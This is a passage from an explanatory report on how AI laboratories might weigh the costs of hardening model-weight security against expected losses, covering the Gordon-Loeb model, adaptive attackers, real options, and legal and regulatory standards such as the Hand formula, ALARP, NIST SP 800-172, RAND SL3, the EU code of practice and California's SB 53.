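In nearly all these cases, organisations accepted serious disruption only after an attack or a reported loss. Los Alamos stopped work when disks seemed to be missing, the US military banned drives after a worm got into its networks, and Google and Microsoft rebuilt their login systems after intruders got in. An exception is Microsoft's move to encryption that future quantum computers should not be able to break, which it brought forward in 2026 and now aims to finish for critical products by 2029. Even there, part of the threat already exists, because an attacker can copy encrypted data now and read it once such a computer is available.

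Organisations that act late lose more, because hardening protects only what the attacker has not yet taken. They still delay, partly because the disruption hardening causes is easier to see than the breaches it prevents. An outage at Microsoft produces complaints within minutes, and the person who caused it has to explain. If key rotation prevents a theft, nobody knows it did. A manager who judges rotation only by its visible results will therefore associate it with outages.

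Experience corrects this very slowly. Suppose a company has a 5% chance of a serious breach each year, and hardening would cut it to 1%. The company has a 60% chance of avoiding one for ten years without hardening, and a 90% chance with it. So ten quiet years after hardening are only about 1.5 times as likely if the measures work as if they do nothing. Someone who starts undecided should end the decade about 60% confident that they work. It would take more than 70 quiet years to reach odds of 20 to 1. If intruders can stay hidden, as capable states often do, a quiet year is even weaker evidence.

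Public records are also biased because investigators write long reports about failures. The Cyber Safety Review Board examined Microsoft because attackers had used an old Microsoft key. It did not look for companies that kept old keys for years and came to no harm, or for companies whose key rotation made a stolen key useless without anyone noticing. Leaving out the first group makes hardening look more necessary than it is, and leaving out the second makes it look less effective. Organisations therefore can't use a handful of famous breaches to decide how much disruption to accept. The board's interviews with Microsoft's competitors are more useful than most such evidence because they show what similar companies had put in place without first suffering this breach.

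False alarms leave a clear record of costs. Opponents of the next stand-down can cite Los Alamos, which spent at least $121 million after a partly false alarm. But the director could not have known on 16 July that the disks did not exist, and waiting for certainty would have failed if they had been real. He could have started with a smaller step, such as the halt to disk work he had ordered the day before, and widened it if the search turned up more problems.

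In June 2023, a rule written by the State Department's security team flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, had raised false alarms before, and the new alerts could have been normal activity. The team rated them as moderate, investigated and called Microsoft the same day, and so uncovered a theft that Microsoft had missed. The rule depended on detailed logs that Microsoft sold only with a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department had not bought that licence, so it had no such logs of its own to search when Microsoft told it a week later that it was also a victim.

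## Weighing disruption against expected loss

Before anyone breaks in, an organisation can compare the cost of hardening with the loss it would prevent, and so avoid acting late. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out a simple model for this comparison. Active Cyber (2026), a trade site, still describes the model as a widely applied benchmark and repeats its most famous result, that security spending should typically not exceed about 37% of expected losses. That figure depends on assumptions that often fail against a state-level attacker, but comparing cost with expected loss is useful even when they do.

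### Where to stop spending

Gordon and Loeb consider a single set of information, such as a customer list or a file of model weights. If the organisation spends nothing more on protecting it, an attack succeeds with probability *v*. The potential loss *L* is the harm from a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack. A laboratory that is sure a state will attack can set the probability of an attack to 1, so *L* equals the harm. The expected loss is *vL*.

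Spending an amount *z* lowers the breach probability from *v* to *S*(*z*). The organisation gains the reduction in expected loss and pays *z* for it, so its net benefit is:

(*v* − *S*(*z*)) × *L* − *z*

The first dollars spent on protection usually reduce expected loss the most, and each further dollar reduces it a little less. The organisation should therefore keep spending until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, because any spending beyond that costs more than it saves.

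Suppose *v* is 0.5, *L* is $100 million, and spending *z* million dollars lowers the breach probability to 0.5/(*z* + 1). The expected loss starts at $50 million. One more dollar saves 50/(*z* + 1)² dollars, which equals 1 when *z* + 1 is the square root of 50, or about 7.1. The best amount to spend is therefore about $6.1 million. The organisation still has a 7% chance of losing $100 million. It accepts this risk because further reductions would cost more than they save.

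The answer is right only if *z* covers both invoices and the cost of operational disruption, including staff time, delayed projects and any lead the laboratory loses to rivals. Losing twenty minutes a day from each of 1,000 engineers would cost about $8.3 million a year, which exceeds the optimum in this example.

### The 37% ceiling

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two families of curves, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/*e* (about 37%) of the expected loss. In the example, the expected loss is $50 million, so this limit is about $18.4 million, three times the actual optimum.

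The first family has the form *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β, where α and β describe how well spending works and β is at least 1. The example belongs to this family, with α and β both set to 1. The most that can be worth spending, as a share of *vL*, is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1). This share is 25% when β is 1 and about 30% when β is 2, and it approaches 1/*e* as β grows.

In the second family, *v*^(α*z* + 1), very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With one set of parameters, Gordon and Loeb found that spending was worthwhile only if *v* was between about 0.1 and 0.7. They mention a company trying to sell a division, where so many people may know about the sale that even mild secrecy costs too much. A laboratory may face the same problem with research ideas that its staff discuss every day, even if it can protect its model weights.

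The ceiling rests on several conditions:

- Every extra dollar lowers the breach probability, but by less than the dollar before, and the curve has no jumps or kinks.
- The organisation has some security already, so new measures have no fixed cost and even the first dollar helps.
- The organisation is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average outcomes.
- The attacker does not change strategy in response.
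- The organisation decides once, with no chance to wait and learn.

The first condition alone guarantees only that the best amount to spend is less than *vL*. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, an article on how to use the model, reports that the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov later extended the 37% result to many more curves, but that the result can still fail when Lelarge's assumptions do not hold.

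A fixed cost is enough to make it fail. If a weight enclave costs $15 million before it stops anyone, and further spending then works as in the example, the best total spend is $21.1 million, or 42% of the expected loss. This still leaves the organisation $21.9 million better off than doing nothing.

### When half the money buys nothing

Now suppose the breach probability stays at 0.5 until spending reaches $30 million and then drops to 0.05. The total cost below is the spending plus the remaining expected loss, in millions of dollars.

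| Spending | Breach probability, smooth curve | Total cost | Breach probability, threshold | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| 6.1 | 7.1% | 13.1 | 50% | 56.1 |
| 15 | 3.1% | 18.1 | 50% | 65 |
| 18.4 | 2.6% | 21 | 50% | 68.4 |
| 30 | 1.6% | 31.6 | 5% | 35 |

With the threshold, the best choice is to spend $30 million, or 60% of the expected loss. An organisation that stopped at the 37% ceiling would waste $18.4 million. Spending half the best amount, $15 million, would also give no protection, so it would be better to spend nothing.

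A small change in the potential loss, *L*, can also change the best choice completely. Spending $30 million lowers the breach probability by 45 percentage points, which is worth more than $30 million only if *L* is above about $66.7 million. The organisation should therefore spend nothing if the potential loss is $66 million, but the full amount if it is $67 million.

Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* credits Kjell Hausken with the first counterexamples to the ceiling. Hausken dropped the condition that each dollar reduces risk by less than the one before. On an S-shaped curve, for instance, the first dollars reduce risk a little, the next ones a lot, and the last ones a little again. The threshold is an extreme version of this curve.

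Willemson kept all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions and still found curves for which the best spending comes close to 50% of the expected loss. He started from threats that an organisation can remove completely for a finite sum. For example, if a breach would cause a $100 million loss and removing the threat costs $50 million, the breach probability after spending $*z* million might be 0.5 × (1 − *z*/50)², and the best amount to spend would be $25 million. When he relaxed one technical condition on smoothness, the share could come close to 100%. The curve is then almost a straight line, so each dollar reduces the breach probability by nearly as much as the one before, and an organisation that finds the first dollar worthwhile has little reason to stop.

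Neither these mathematical examples nor Gordon and Loeb's curves come from measurements of real systems, and Willemson says there is no reason to assume that either of the original families matches a real case. But thresholds are plausible when a determined attacker has several routes to the same file. Suppose a state will make one attempt to steal a laboratory's weights, either over the network, through a bribed employee or through tampered equipment, and has a 50% chance of success whichever route it uses. Closing each route costs $10 million. If the laboratory spends $15 million, it closes one route and half of another, and the state uses the third. The risk stays at 50% until the laboratory closes all three, which costs $30 million.

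In practice, half-measures are seldom completely useless. They may still stop criminals, and closing two routes lets the security team concentrate on watching the third. But a laboratory that justifies its spending by the threat from states shouldn't count protection against criminals as protection against states.

A threshold also makes it expensive to stop partway. Completing the $30 million programme leaves a laboratory $15 million better off on average than doing nothing, while giving up after spending $15 million leaves it $15 million worse off. Starting is therefore worthwhile only if the laboratory has a better than even chance of finishing. Once it has spent the first half, the second half costs $15 million and saves $45 million on average, so that is a bad time to cut the budget.

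### Probabilities that past losses cannot supply

All of these calculations need a value for *v*, which an organisation can't get by counting its past breaches, because prevented thefts never appear in the count. Gordon (2007), in *Incentives for Improving Cybersecurity in the Private Sector*, told a US congressional subcommittee that this makes the benefits of security especially hard to estimate. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, interviewed and surveyed executives and found that firms of all kinds had trouble putting a dollar value on future losses.

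Gordon still thought organisations should make estimates, even when doing so is difficult. He called the model a "framework" and thought the chance of finding the true optimum was close to zero, but he argued that organisations that use sound economic principles will do better on average than those that ignore them.

This is a good defence if the curve is smooth. Suppose the laboratory in the first example wrongly thinks *v* is 0.25. It will spend $4 million instead of $6.1 million, and its total cost will rise by less than $1 million, from $13.1 million to $14 million. With the threshold, the same mistake costs $15 million. The laboratory expects $30 million of hardening to save only $20 million, so it does nothing and carries an expected loss of $50 million instead of a total cost of $35 million.

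The laboratory can sometimes avoid this by asking how large a reduction in risk would justify the spending. If a breach would cost $100 million, $30 million of hardening has to cut its probability by at least 30 percentage points. If a breach would cost $1 billion, 3 points are enough. At that size of loss, experts who disagree about whether the measures would cut the probability by 10 points or 40 would still agree that the spending was justified. But they would first have to agree on the size of the loss, which may be just as hard to settle.

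### An attacker who adapts

Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that they do not consider how attackers change strategy in response to new security, as criminals did when British banks replaced signatures with PINs. Fraud in shops fell, but thieves began using cloned British cards at foreign cash machines, and losses from purchases made without the physical card rose much higher than the banks had forecast. Böhme and Moore (2010), who describe the case, note that the banks correctly predicted lower losses from cards lost or stolen in Britain but underestimated how quickly thieves would switch to other kinds of fraud.

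Two security measures can be worth much more together than separately when the attacker adapts. Suppose a state has a 40% chance of stealing a laboratory's weights over the network and a 30% chance of doing so by bribing someone, and chooses whichever route is more likely to succeed. An air gap would cut the chance of network theft to 5%, and stricter controls on staff would cut the chance of theft by bribery to 5%. Each measure costs $12 million, and a theft would cost $100 million.

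| Measures | Attacker's best chance | Reduction in expected loss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap only | 30% | $10 million | $12 million |
| Staff controls only | 40% | None | $12 million |
| Both | 5% | $35 million | $24 million |

A manager who assessed each measure separately would reject both, even though the two together save $11 million more than they cost. Someone who looked only at network theft would make the opposite mistake and credit the air gap with saving $35 million, when by itself it would save $10 million.

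Some economists model the attacker as well as the defender. Hausken (2006), in a separate paper from his work on the ceiling, advises firms to analyse attackers as competitors. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) works out the best decisions for both sides. In its model, the defender's best spending is generally well above what Gordon and Loeb's model recommends, and it can jump when the system's initial vulnerability changes.

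In the original model, *S*(*z*) could stand for the breach probability after the attacker has adapted, which would preserve the rule of comparing the reduction in expected loss with its cost. But the curve may then have flat stretches and sudden drops, as in the table above, and the best spending is not guaranteed to stay below 37%.

### Losses that are final or fall on outsiders

Gordon and Loeb say their model is not meant for catastrophic losses or for protecting national assets. A risk-neutral company would be indifferent between losing $50 million for certain and taking a 50% chance of losing $100 million, but a company that would be ruined by a $100 million loss might pay far more than $50 million to avoid that risk.

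Economists often model this kind of caution by assuming that people care about percentage changes in their wealth (logarithmic utility). Under this assumption, an owner who has $110 million and a 50% chance of losing $100 million of it would be equally happy with a certain $33 million. The owner would therefore pay up to $77 million to remove the risk, which is more than the expected loss of $50 million.

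Large companies may not need to be this cautious about their own finances. Gordon and colleagues studied major breaches at Target, Neiman Marcus, RSA and JPMorgan Chase, and concluded that such breaches often hurt earnings in the same year but usually have no significant long-term financial effect. A company whose main asset is a single model has fewer other assets to offset a loss. But it keeps its own copy after a theft, so it loses its advantage over whoever now holds the stolen copy. That advantage may be worth more or less than the model cost to train.

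Even for a risk-neutral organisation, it matters which mistakes can be corrected later. A laboratory can relax its rules next year if they prove too strict, but it can't undo the theft of its model weights if they prove too lax. This favours hardening when the laboratory is unsure. The argument is weaker if the disruption is also permanent, for example if the best researchers leave and don't come back, or if a missed product launch gives a rival a lasting lead.

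The developer may also not bear most of the harm. If a state uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer the damage. Gordon told Congress that a firm pays all the costs of its security but does not receive all the benefits, so it may spend too little. Gordon and colleagues found that executives considered outsiders' losses little, if at all, when investing in security.

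Suppose that $60 million of the $100 million loss in the threshold example falls on the laboratory and $40 million on others. The laboratory can spend $30 million to cut the probability of a breach by 45 percentage points. This reduces its own expected loss by only $27 million, so it does better by doing nothing. But the same measures reduce the total expected loss by $45 million. A laboratory that correctly calculates its own interest can therefore refuse protection whose total benefit exceeds its cost.

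Adding outsiders' losses to *L* answers the mathematical part of this objection. Gordon and colleagues adapted the model in this way to find the most a firm should spend for society's benefit. American courts use a similar comparison, the Hand formula, to judge whether someone took enough care. But including those losses in the model gives the firm no reason to spend more unless someone makes it pay for the harm or helps it pay for the protection.

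### When waiting makes sense

Organisations that increase security spending only after a breach are not always careless. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn argued in 2003 for a "wait-and-see" approach to some security investments, based on the theory of real options. A real option is the opportunity, without the obligation, to invest later. A company that waits may learn that it doesn't need the investment before spending the money. Gordon told Congress that deferring certain investments is often best because their benefits are so hard to estimate.

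Suppose there is a 40% chance that a laboratory's next model will be good enough for a state to try to steal it. If it is, $30 million of hardening will save $45 million, as in the threshold example. Otherwise the hardening will save nothing. If the laboratory hardens now, it pays $30 million for an average saving of $18 million, a net loss of $12 million. If it can wait until it knows how good the model is and still harden in time, it gains $15 million in 40% of cases and pays nothing in the rest, for an average gain of $6 million.

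Böhme and Moore reach a similar conclusion from their model of repeated attacks, the iterated weakest link. A defender faces 25 possible attacks and knows what each defence costs, but knows only roughly what each attack would cost the attacker. In each round, the defender chooses which defences to buy. The attacker, who knows the true costs, then uses the cheapest remaining attack if it is profitable. The defender learns from that attack which gap to close next.

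One paper compares a defender who must buy all defences at the start with one who can add them later. The level of uncertainty is how far the true costs of attacks may differ from what the defender expects.

| Uncertainty | Defences bought at the start, no later additions | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start, later additions possible | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
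| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At moderate uncertainty, a defender that can add defences later buys fewer at the start and suffers more attacks, but gets a better return than one that must buy everything at once. Each dollar spent on security returns about 53 cents beyond its cost, compared with 31 cents for the defender that buys all at once. When uncertainty is high, a defender with only one chance to buy gives up on defending because it can't tell which defences would help.

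In this example, a successful attack costs $25,000 and the defended asset is worth $1 million, so the defender can absorb the losses while learning from attacks. A laboratory protecting model weights can't, because the weights may be stolen in the same attack that reveals the gap. If attacks were equally likely in every round, a 6.1% rate per round would give the laboratory a 47% chance of at least one theft in ten rounds. If a theft goes unnoticed, the laboratory might not learn anything from it. And unlike Böhme and Moore's attacker, states don't need an attack to be profitable.

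Böhme and Moore point out two limits. A moderately uncertain defender should buy more defences at the start if they require large investments that it can't recover. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own losses, and say that governments may need to respond when underinvestment harms others.

A laboratory can still justify waiting to add defenses if it has another way to learn where it is weak. It can hire people to attack its systems, study breaches at other companies, or ask intelligence agencies for warnings. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model to the period before a system goes into use. It treats secure engineering as an investment that both reduces the defender's uncertainty about flaws and raises the attacker's costs. This investment provides some of the information that the defender in the original model gets from successful thefts.

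### Paying now to keep an option open

Waiting also works only if the laboratory can act quickly enough once it knows more. It can install a software update within days of a warning, but it can't build an isolated data centre that quickly, and some protections against the most capable states may take years to develop.

Suppose the hardening in the last example takes three years to build, and the laboratory will know only one year ahead whether its model is good enough to attract a state. If it waits until then to start building, it will finish too late. But it could pay $4 million now to design the facility, secure a site and order the equipment with the longest delivery times, and then finish the rest within a year if needed. It would still have to pay the full $30 million if it went ahead. The table compares each choice with never hardening, in millions of dollars.

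| Choice | A state targets the model (40%) | No state does (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | +15 | −30 | −12 |
| Wait and do nothing until the warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prepare now, build after the warning | +11 | −4 | +2 |

Preparing is the best choice, even though the laboratory will probably never use what it pays for. It costs $4 million and restores the option to wait, which was worth $6 million when the laboratory could build quickly. With these numbers, preparing is best when the chance that a state will target the model is between about 27% and 87%. Below that range the laboratory should do nothing, and above it, it should build at once.

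Preparation also disrupts work very little, because researchers can keep working while architects plan the building. Most of the disruption comes only if the laboratory moves its work there. However, the $4 million is wasted if the laboratory wouldn't go ahead after a warning. It should therefore decide in advance what evidence would trigger construction and who can order it, since a warning will probably be ambiguous and may come just as the laboratory is about to release a product.

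## Legal and official standards for how much protection is enough

A court, regulator or government customer may judge a laboratory's security by a different test from the laboratory's own, and reach a different conclusion from the same figures.

Suppose a laboratory's research network produces work worth $300 million a year. Disconnecting it from the internet would reduce that output by a tenth, or $30 million a year, and would cut the yearly chance that a state steals the model weights from 4% to 2%. A theft would do $1 billion of harm, mostly to people outside the laboratory, so disconnecting would reduce expected harm by $20 million a year.

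| Kind of standard | Question | Answer for the research network |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing (American negligence law) | Does the precaution cost less than the harm it prevents? | The laboratory may stay connected |
| Weighted balancing (British safety law) | Is the cost grossly disproportionate to the risk? | It probably has to disconnect |
| Accountable acceptance (US federal practice) | Will a named official take responsibility for the remaining risk? | It may do either, if the official agrees |
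| Attacker or asset first (NIST SP 800-172, RAND's SL3) | What would stop this attacker, or protect this asset? | It must disconnect if nothing else would be enough |

### The sunken barge and the silent radios

The best-known American formula for reasonable care comes from a dispute about a barge. In January 1944, a tug's crew adjusted the ropes holding a row of barges at a Manhattan pier, and the row broke loose. One barge, the Anna C, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, who looked after the barge, had left 21 hours before the row broke loose.

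Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability *P* that the barge would break loose, the injury *L* it would then cause, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that crews were constantly moving barges in a crowded wartime harbour, where haste made accidents likely, and concluded that the owner should have had a bargee on board during daylight working hours. The owner could therefore recover only two thirds of the damages from the sinking. But Hand also wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", because a bargee has to go ashore at times. So the burden includes operational disruption as well as money.

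If a precaution only lowers the probability of harm, its burden should be weighed against the reduction in expected loss. Disconnecting the research network costs $30 million and reduces expected loss by $20 million, so the laboratory would not be negligent if it stayed connected. It would have to disconnect if that cut the yearly chance of theft by more than three percentage points.

The answer can also change from month to month. Hand noted that the danger is greater when a storm threatens. Suppose an intelligence agency warns the laboratory that a state is preparing an operation, so the chance of theft over the next month is now 2%, and disconnecting would halve it. A month offline would cost $2.5 million and reduce the expected loss by $10 million, so the laboratory should disconnect for the month, even though it should stay connected in an ordinary year.

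The laboratory could not defend itself just by showing that its rivals stay connected too. Hand had rejected that defence in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs passed a sheltered anchorage in Delaware, met a gale off New Jersey and lost a coal barge each. Four other tows had taken shelter after a morning forecast. An evening broadcast predicted even stronger winds, but neither tug had a working radio. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios, while the others left it to their crews. The court still held the tugs liable. Hand wrote that common practice is usually prudent, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. American courts still cite the case for the rule that an industry's custom is evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence.

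*The T.J. Hooper* gives only limited support for air gaps. A radio was cheap, reliable and already on sale, whereas a laboratory that disconnected would lose a tenth of its research. RAND said that some measures against the most capable states have not been developed yet, and no court could reasonably blame a laboratory for lacking those. The precedent applies much better to cheap controls that some companies already use, such as hardware security keys or the automatic replacement of old signing keys.

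Negligence law has a larger weakness when the attacker is a state. Plaintiffs have to prove their case, but outsiders rarely know how likely a theft was or what would have prevented it. Plaintiffs might also struggle to show that the laboratory owed them a duty, or that its carelessness, rather than the foreign state's decision to attack, caused their loss. Even a successful claim compensates people only after the theft. The prospect of damages may make laboratories more careful, but less so if they expect most victims to lose in court.

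### When the cost may exceed the benefit

British safety law requires an organisation to justify leaving out a precaution. The test comes from a case in which part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every such road. An owner who had not done so could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not "reasonably practicable", as CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains.

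The Court of Appeal held in 1949 that a mine owner must weigh a risk against the sacrifice needed to prevent it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may refuse the precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Most of the disruption that security hardening causes in daily work falls under time and trouble.

British regulators describe the result as reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *ALARP "at a glance"*, which the Health and Safety Executive wrote for its inspectors, gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

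Most cases fall between these, and there is no official formula for them. HSE reports that its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb put to a public inquiry in 1987. For risks to workers, costs may be up to three times the benefits. For risks to the public, they may be up to twice the benefits if the risk is low and ten times if it is high. The table applies these factors to the research network, where disconnection still costs $30 million a year and a theft does $1 billion of harm.

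| Test | Smallest cut in the yearly chance of theft that makes disconnecting necessary |
|---|---|
| Costs may equal benefits (Hand formula) | 3 percentage points |
| Costs may be twice the benefits | 1.5 points |
| Costs may be three times the benefits | 1 point |
| Costs may be ten times the benefits | 0.3 points |

Disconnecting lowers the chance of theft by two percentage points, so any of the British factors would require the laboratory to do it, even though it costs $10 million a year more than it saves. One reason to accept that loss is that the estimates may be wrong, and the laboratory could later reconnect but could not reverse a theft.

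The burden of proof matters even more than the factor, because nobody can measure a state's intentions well. HSE says that organisations should vary their assumptions to see whether the answer changes, particularly when they use a cost-benefit analysis to argue against a measure. If experts put the reduction anywhere between half a point and four points, the cost is between six times and three quarters of the benefit. With a factor of three, the laboratory cannot show gross disproportion across that whole range, so it would have to disconnect or find better evidence. In an American negligence case, the same uncertainty would help the laboratory, because the victim has to prove that the precaution was worth its cost.

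Inspectors seldom need such calculations. They usually compare a company's measures with recognised good practice, and HSE does not let a company use cost-benefit analysis to undermine existing good practice. When a technology is too new for good practice to exist, inspectors weigh the risk against the sacrifice. HSE also warns them not to treat a measure as compulsory just because a few employers have adopted it. Hand was more willing to call the tugs careless for lacking radios that a few others had, though radios were cheap.

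ALARP is a health and safety test, and no British court has to apply it to the theft of model weights. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* also points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and predates the 1974 act under which HSE now prosecutes employers. A defendant might therefore dispute how strictly the test applies. But governments could use the same weighting for security if they wanted organisations to bear more disruption than a simple cost-benefit comparison would justify.

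The European Union chose a looser test for cybersecurity. Its NIS2 directive of 2022 covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing, and requires them to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures. They must consider the state of the art, the cost, their size and exposure to risk, and how likely and severe an incident would be, including the effects on society and the economy. Harm to outsiders therefore counts, as it does under ALARP, but the directive contains no presumption that an organisation must adopt a measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate.

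Under NIS2, comparing the $30 million cost with the $20 million benefit would not be enough. A regulator would probably also ask whether the laboratory could get most of the protection for less, for example by disconnecting only the machines that hold the weights. If that cost $5 million a year and cut the chance of theft by 1.5 points, disconnecting everything else would cost another $25 million and save only another $5 million. The extra cost would be five times the extra benefit, which would exceed even the British factor for workers. Whichever balancing test applies, the laboratory should therefore weigh the added cost of each step against its added benefit.

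### A named official accepts the risk

In US federal agencies, a senior manager judges whether a computer system is protected well enough to operate. Under NIST's SP 800-37, staff choose the system's security controls, assess whether they work, and list the remaining weaknesses with dates for fixing them. They give these records to the manager, called the authorising official, who either allows the system to operate or refuses. By allowing it, the official accepts the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the chosen protections in place. The official cannot delegate this decision.

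A companion document, SP 800-39, covers risk across the whole agency. The agency's leaders decide how much risk to tolerate, and officials then judge individual systems against that limit. They may accept, avoid, reduce, share or transfer a risk, and they weigh these choices against the agency's mission.

The official responsible for the research network could leave it connected, record the 4% yearly chance of theft and explain why losing a tenth of the research would do more damage. Another official could disconnect it and accept the remaining 2% chance. Both would have followed the procedure, which doesn't determine who is right. It does make someone with authority over the system consider the research and the security together, and it leaves a record that investigators can check.

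Leaving the decision to an official suits threats from states because the official can act on secret intelligence that a court or the public might never see, and can decide without waiting for experts to agree on a probability. The official can also set conditions. For example, the network might stay connected for six months while engineers build a separate enclave for the weights, then lose its approval if they haven't finished.

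The weakness of the federal procedure is that the person who accepts the risk may not be the one who suffers from it. An official whose superiors praise research output, and who will have moved to another job before anyone discovers a theft, has good reason to approve. Federal officials at least answer to inspectors general and Congress. If a company's chief executive accepts a 4% chance of $1 billion of harm, most of it would fall on people outside the company, who have no say and may never find out. A company that copies the federal procedure therefore needs someone outside the research team who can refuse approval, and probably someone outside the company who can read the file.

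### Starting from the attacker

The balancing tests require a probability of theft, the figure laboratories know least about. An alternative is to decide which attacker to stop, or which asset to protect, and then work out what protection that requires.

NIST's SP 800-172, first published in 2021, supplements SP 800-171, which sets basic security rules for companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. SP 800-172 adds requirements for protecting information linked to a critical programme or a high-value asset against the "advanced persistent threat", meaning skilled, well-resourced attackers, including state-level ones, who keep trying for a long time. The 2021 edition has 35 of these requirements. For example, two people must approve critical operations, and the company must isolate parts of its systems. It must also prepare to limit the damage and keep working if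 an attacker gets in.

A company must meet these requirements only when a federal agency writes them into its contract, and the agency can choose which ones to include. If an agency required isolation for the research network, the laboratory could not refuse on the grounds that it would lose a tenth of its output. The laboratory might still be able to choose a less disruptive method, because SP 800-172 allows logical isolation (separation by software and network rules) as well as physical isolation.

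RAND applied this approach to AI in *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026). RAND intends this framework as a standard, unlike the lists in its 2024 report. It consists of 262 controls adapted from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and addresses 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed it so that a developer could introduce the controls gradually within six to 12 months. A developer starting with none of them would have to add an average of 22 to 44 a month, but one with good security will already have many.

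SL3 is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, and only the draft SL5 standard is aimed at the most capable states. A laboratory that meets SL3 has therefore not shown that it can stop a state. Some SL3 controls will still make a state's work harder, and those against insiders may hinder a state that recruits an employee. But if the laboratory in the example fears a state, it still has to decide whether to disconnect the research network, even if it meets SL3.

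An organization that starts by choosing which attacker to stop still has to weigh disruption against expected loss when it makes that choice. A laboratory that plans for criminals may be able to keep its network connected, while one that plans for a state's top-priority operations may have to disconnect it and do much more. Once the laboratory has chosen, it can reject half-measures that would leave that attacker a way in.

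These standards are still being developed. The programme of a July workshop run by NIST (2026) included talks on RAND's SL3, the draft SL5 standard, and a framework for data-centre standards from CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards. A speaker from the University of Bristol described applying Britain's Cyber Assessment Framework, which the government wrote for essential services, to an AI supercomputer.

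### What AI rules require

The rules specific to advanced AI all mention the security of models or the systems that run them, but none sets a level of protection that would stop a state attacker.

| Rule | What a developer has to do about security | Legal force | Does it reach state attackers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Specify which attackers it will protect against, and take suitable measures | Voluntary, but helps to show compliance with the binding AI Act | Yes, if the developer counts them among the attackers it expects |
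| California's SB 53 | Publish how it secures unreleased model weights | Binding | Its wording includes them, but it sets no level of protection |
| New York's RAISE Act | Describe its cybersecurity protections | Binding from January 2027 | No fixed level of protection against them |
| NIST's draft SP 800-239 | Nothing compulsory | Voluntary draft | It lists them as threats, but sets no level of protection |

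The EU's voluntary code goes further than the other official standards. The European Commission released it in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, which requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects the code's Safety and Security chapter to influence practice in other countries.

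A developer that signs the code must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders not working for a state, and any others the developer expects. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the security measures then depend on this goal. The code therefore partly bases the required protection on the attacker, but the developer has a large say in which attackers to include. The code does not list states among the attackers every developer must stop. However, the developer must consider its models' current and likely future capabilities, so it would be hard to justify leaving out states for a model that an intelligence service would obviously want.

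The measures are fairly demanding. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists insider-threat training, checks on employees' integrity, outside security reviews and red-teaming, in which hired experts attack the developer's systems to find weaknesses. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says measures will often need to be at least state of the art to be appropriate, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer that named states as potential attackers in its Security Goal might therefore find it hard to keep its research network connected if leading rivals had disconnected theirs.

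California, by contrast, requires developers to disclose their protections but doesn't set how strong those protections must be. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), SB 53 requires developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties", and to update the description at least once a year. A foreign intelligence service is an external party, so the description should cover it. But a developer could comply by honestly describing protections that would stop only criminals. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states that the law aims to increase transparency, and acknowledges that safety will also depend on how developers themselves behave.

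Disclosure puts pressure on a developer only if outsiders can judge what it publishes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that developers may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. This is sensible, since a full description of the defences around a model's weights would help an attacker, but it means customers and researchers will learn least about the defences that matter most against a state.

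New York's legislature first passed a stronger bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised that version because it required reasonable cybersecurity protections and banned the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The group argued that these rules would give the public a way to act against companies that failed to protect it. A duty to be reasonable would again require the weighing in the Hand formula, but the state government would bring the case instead of an injured person. Lawmakers then revised the bill to follow California's disclosure model more closely. The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

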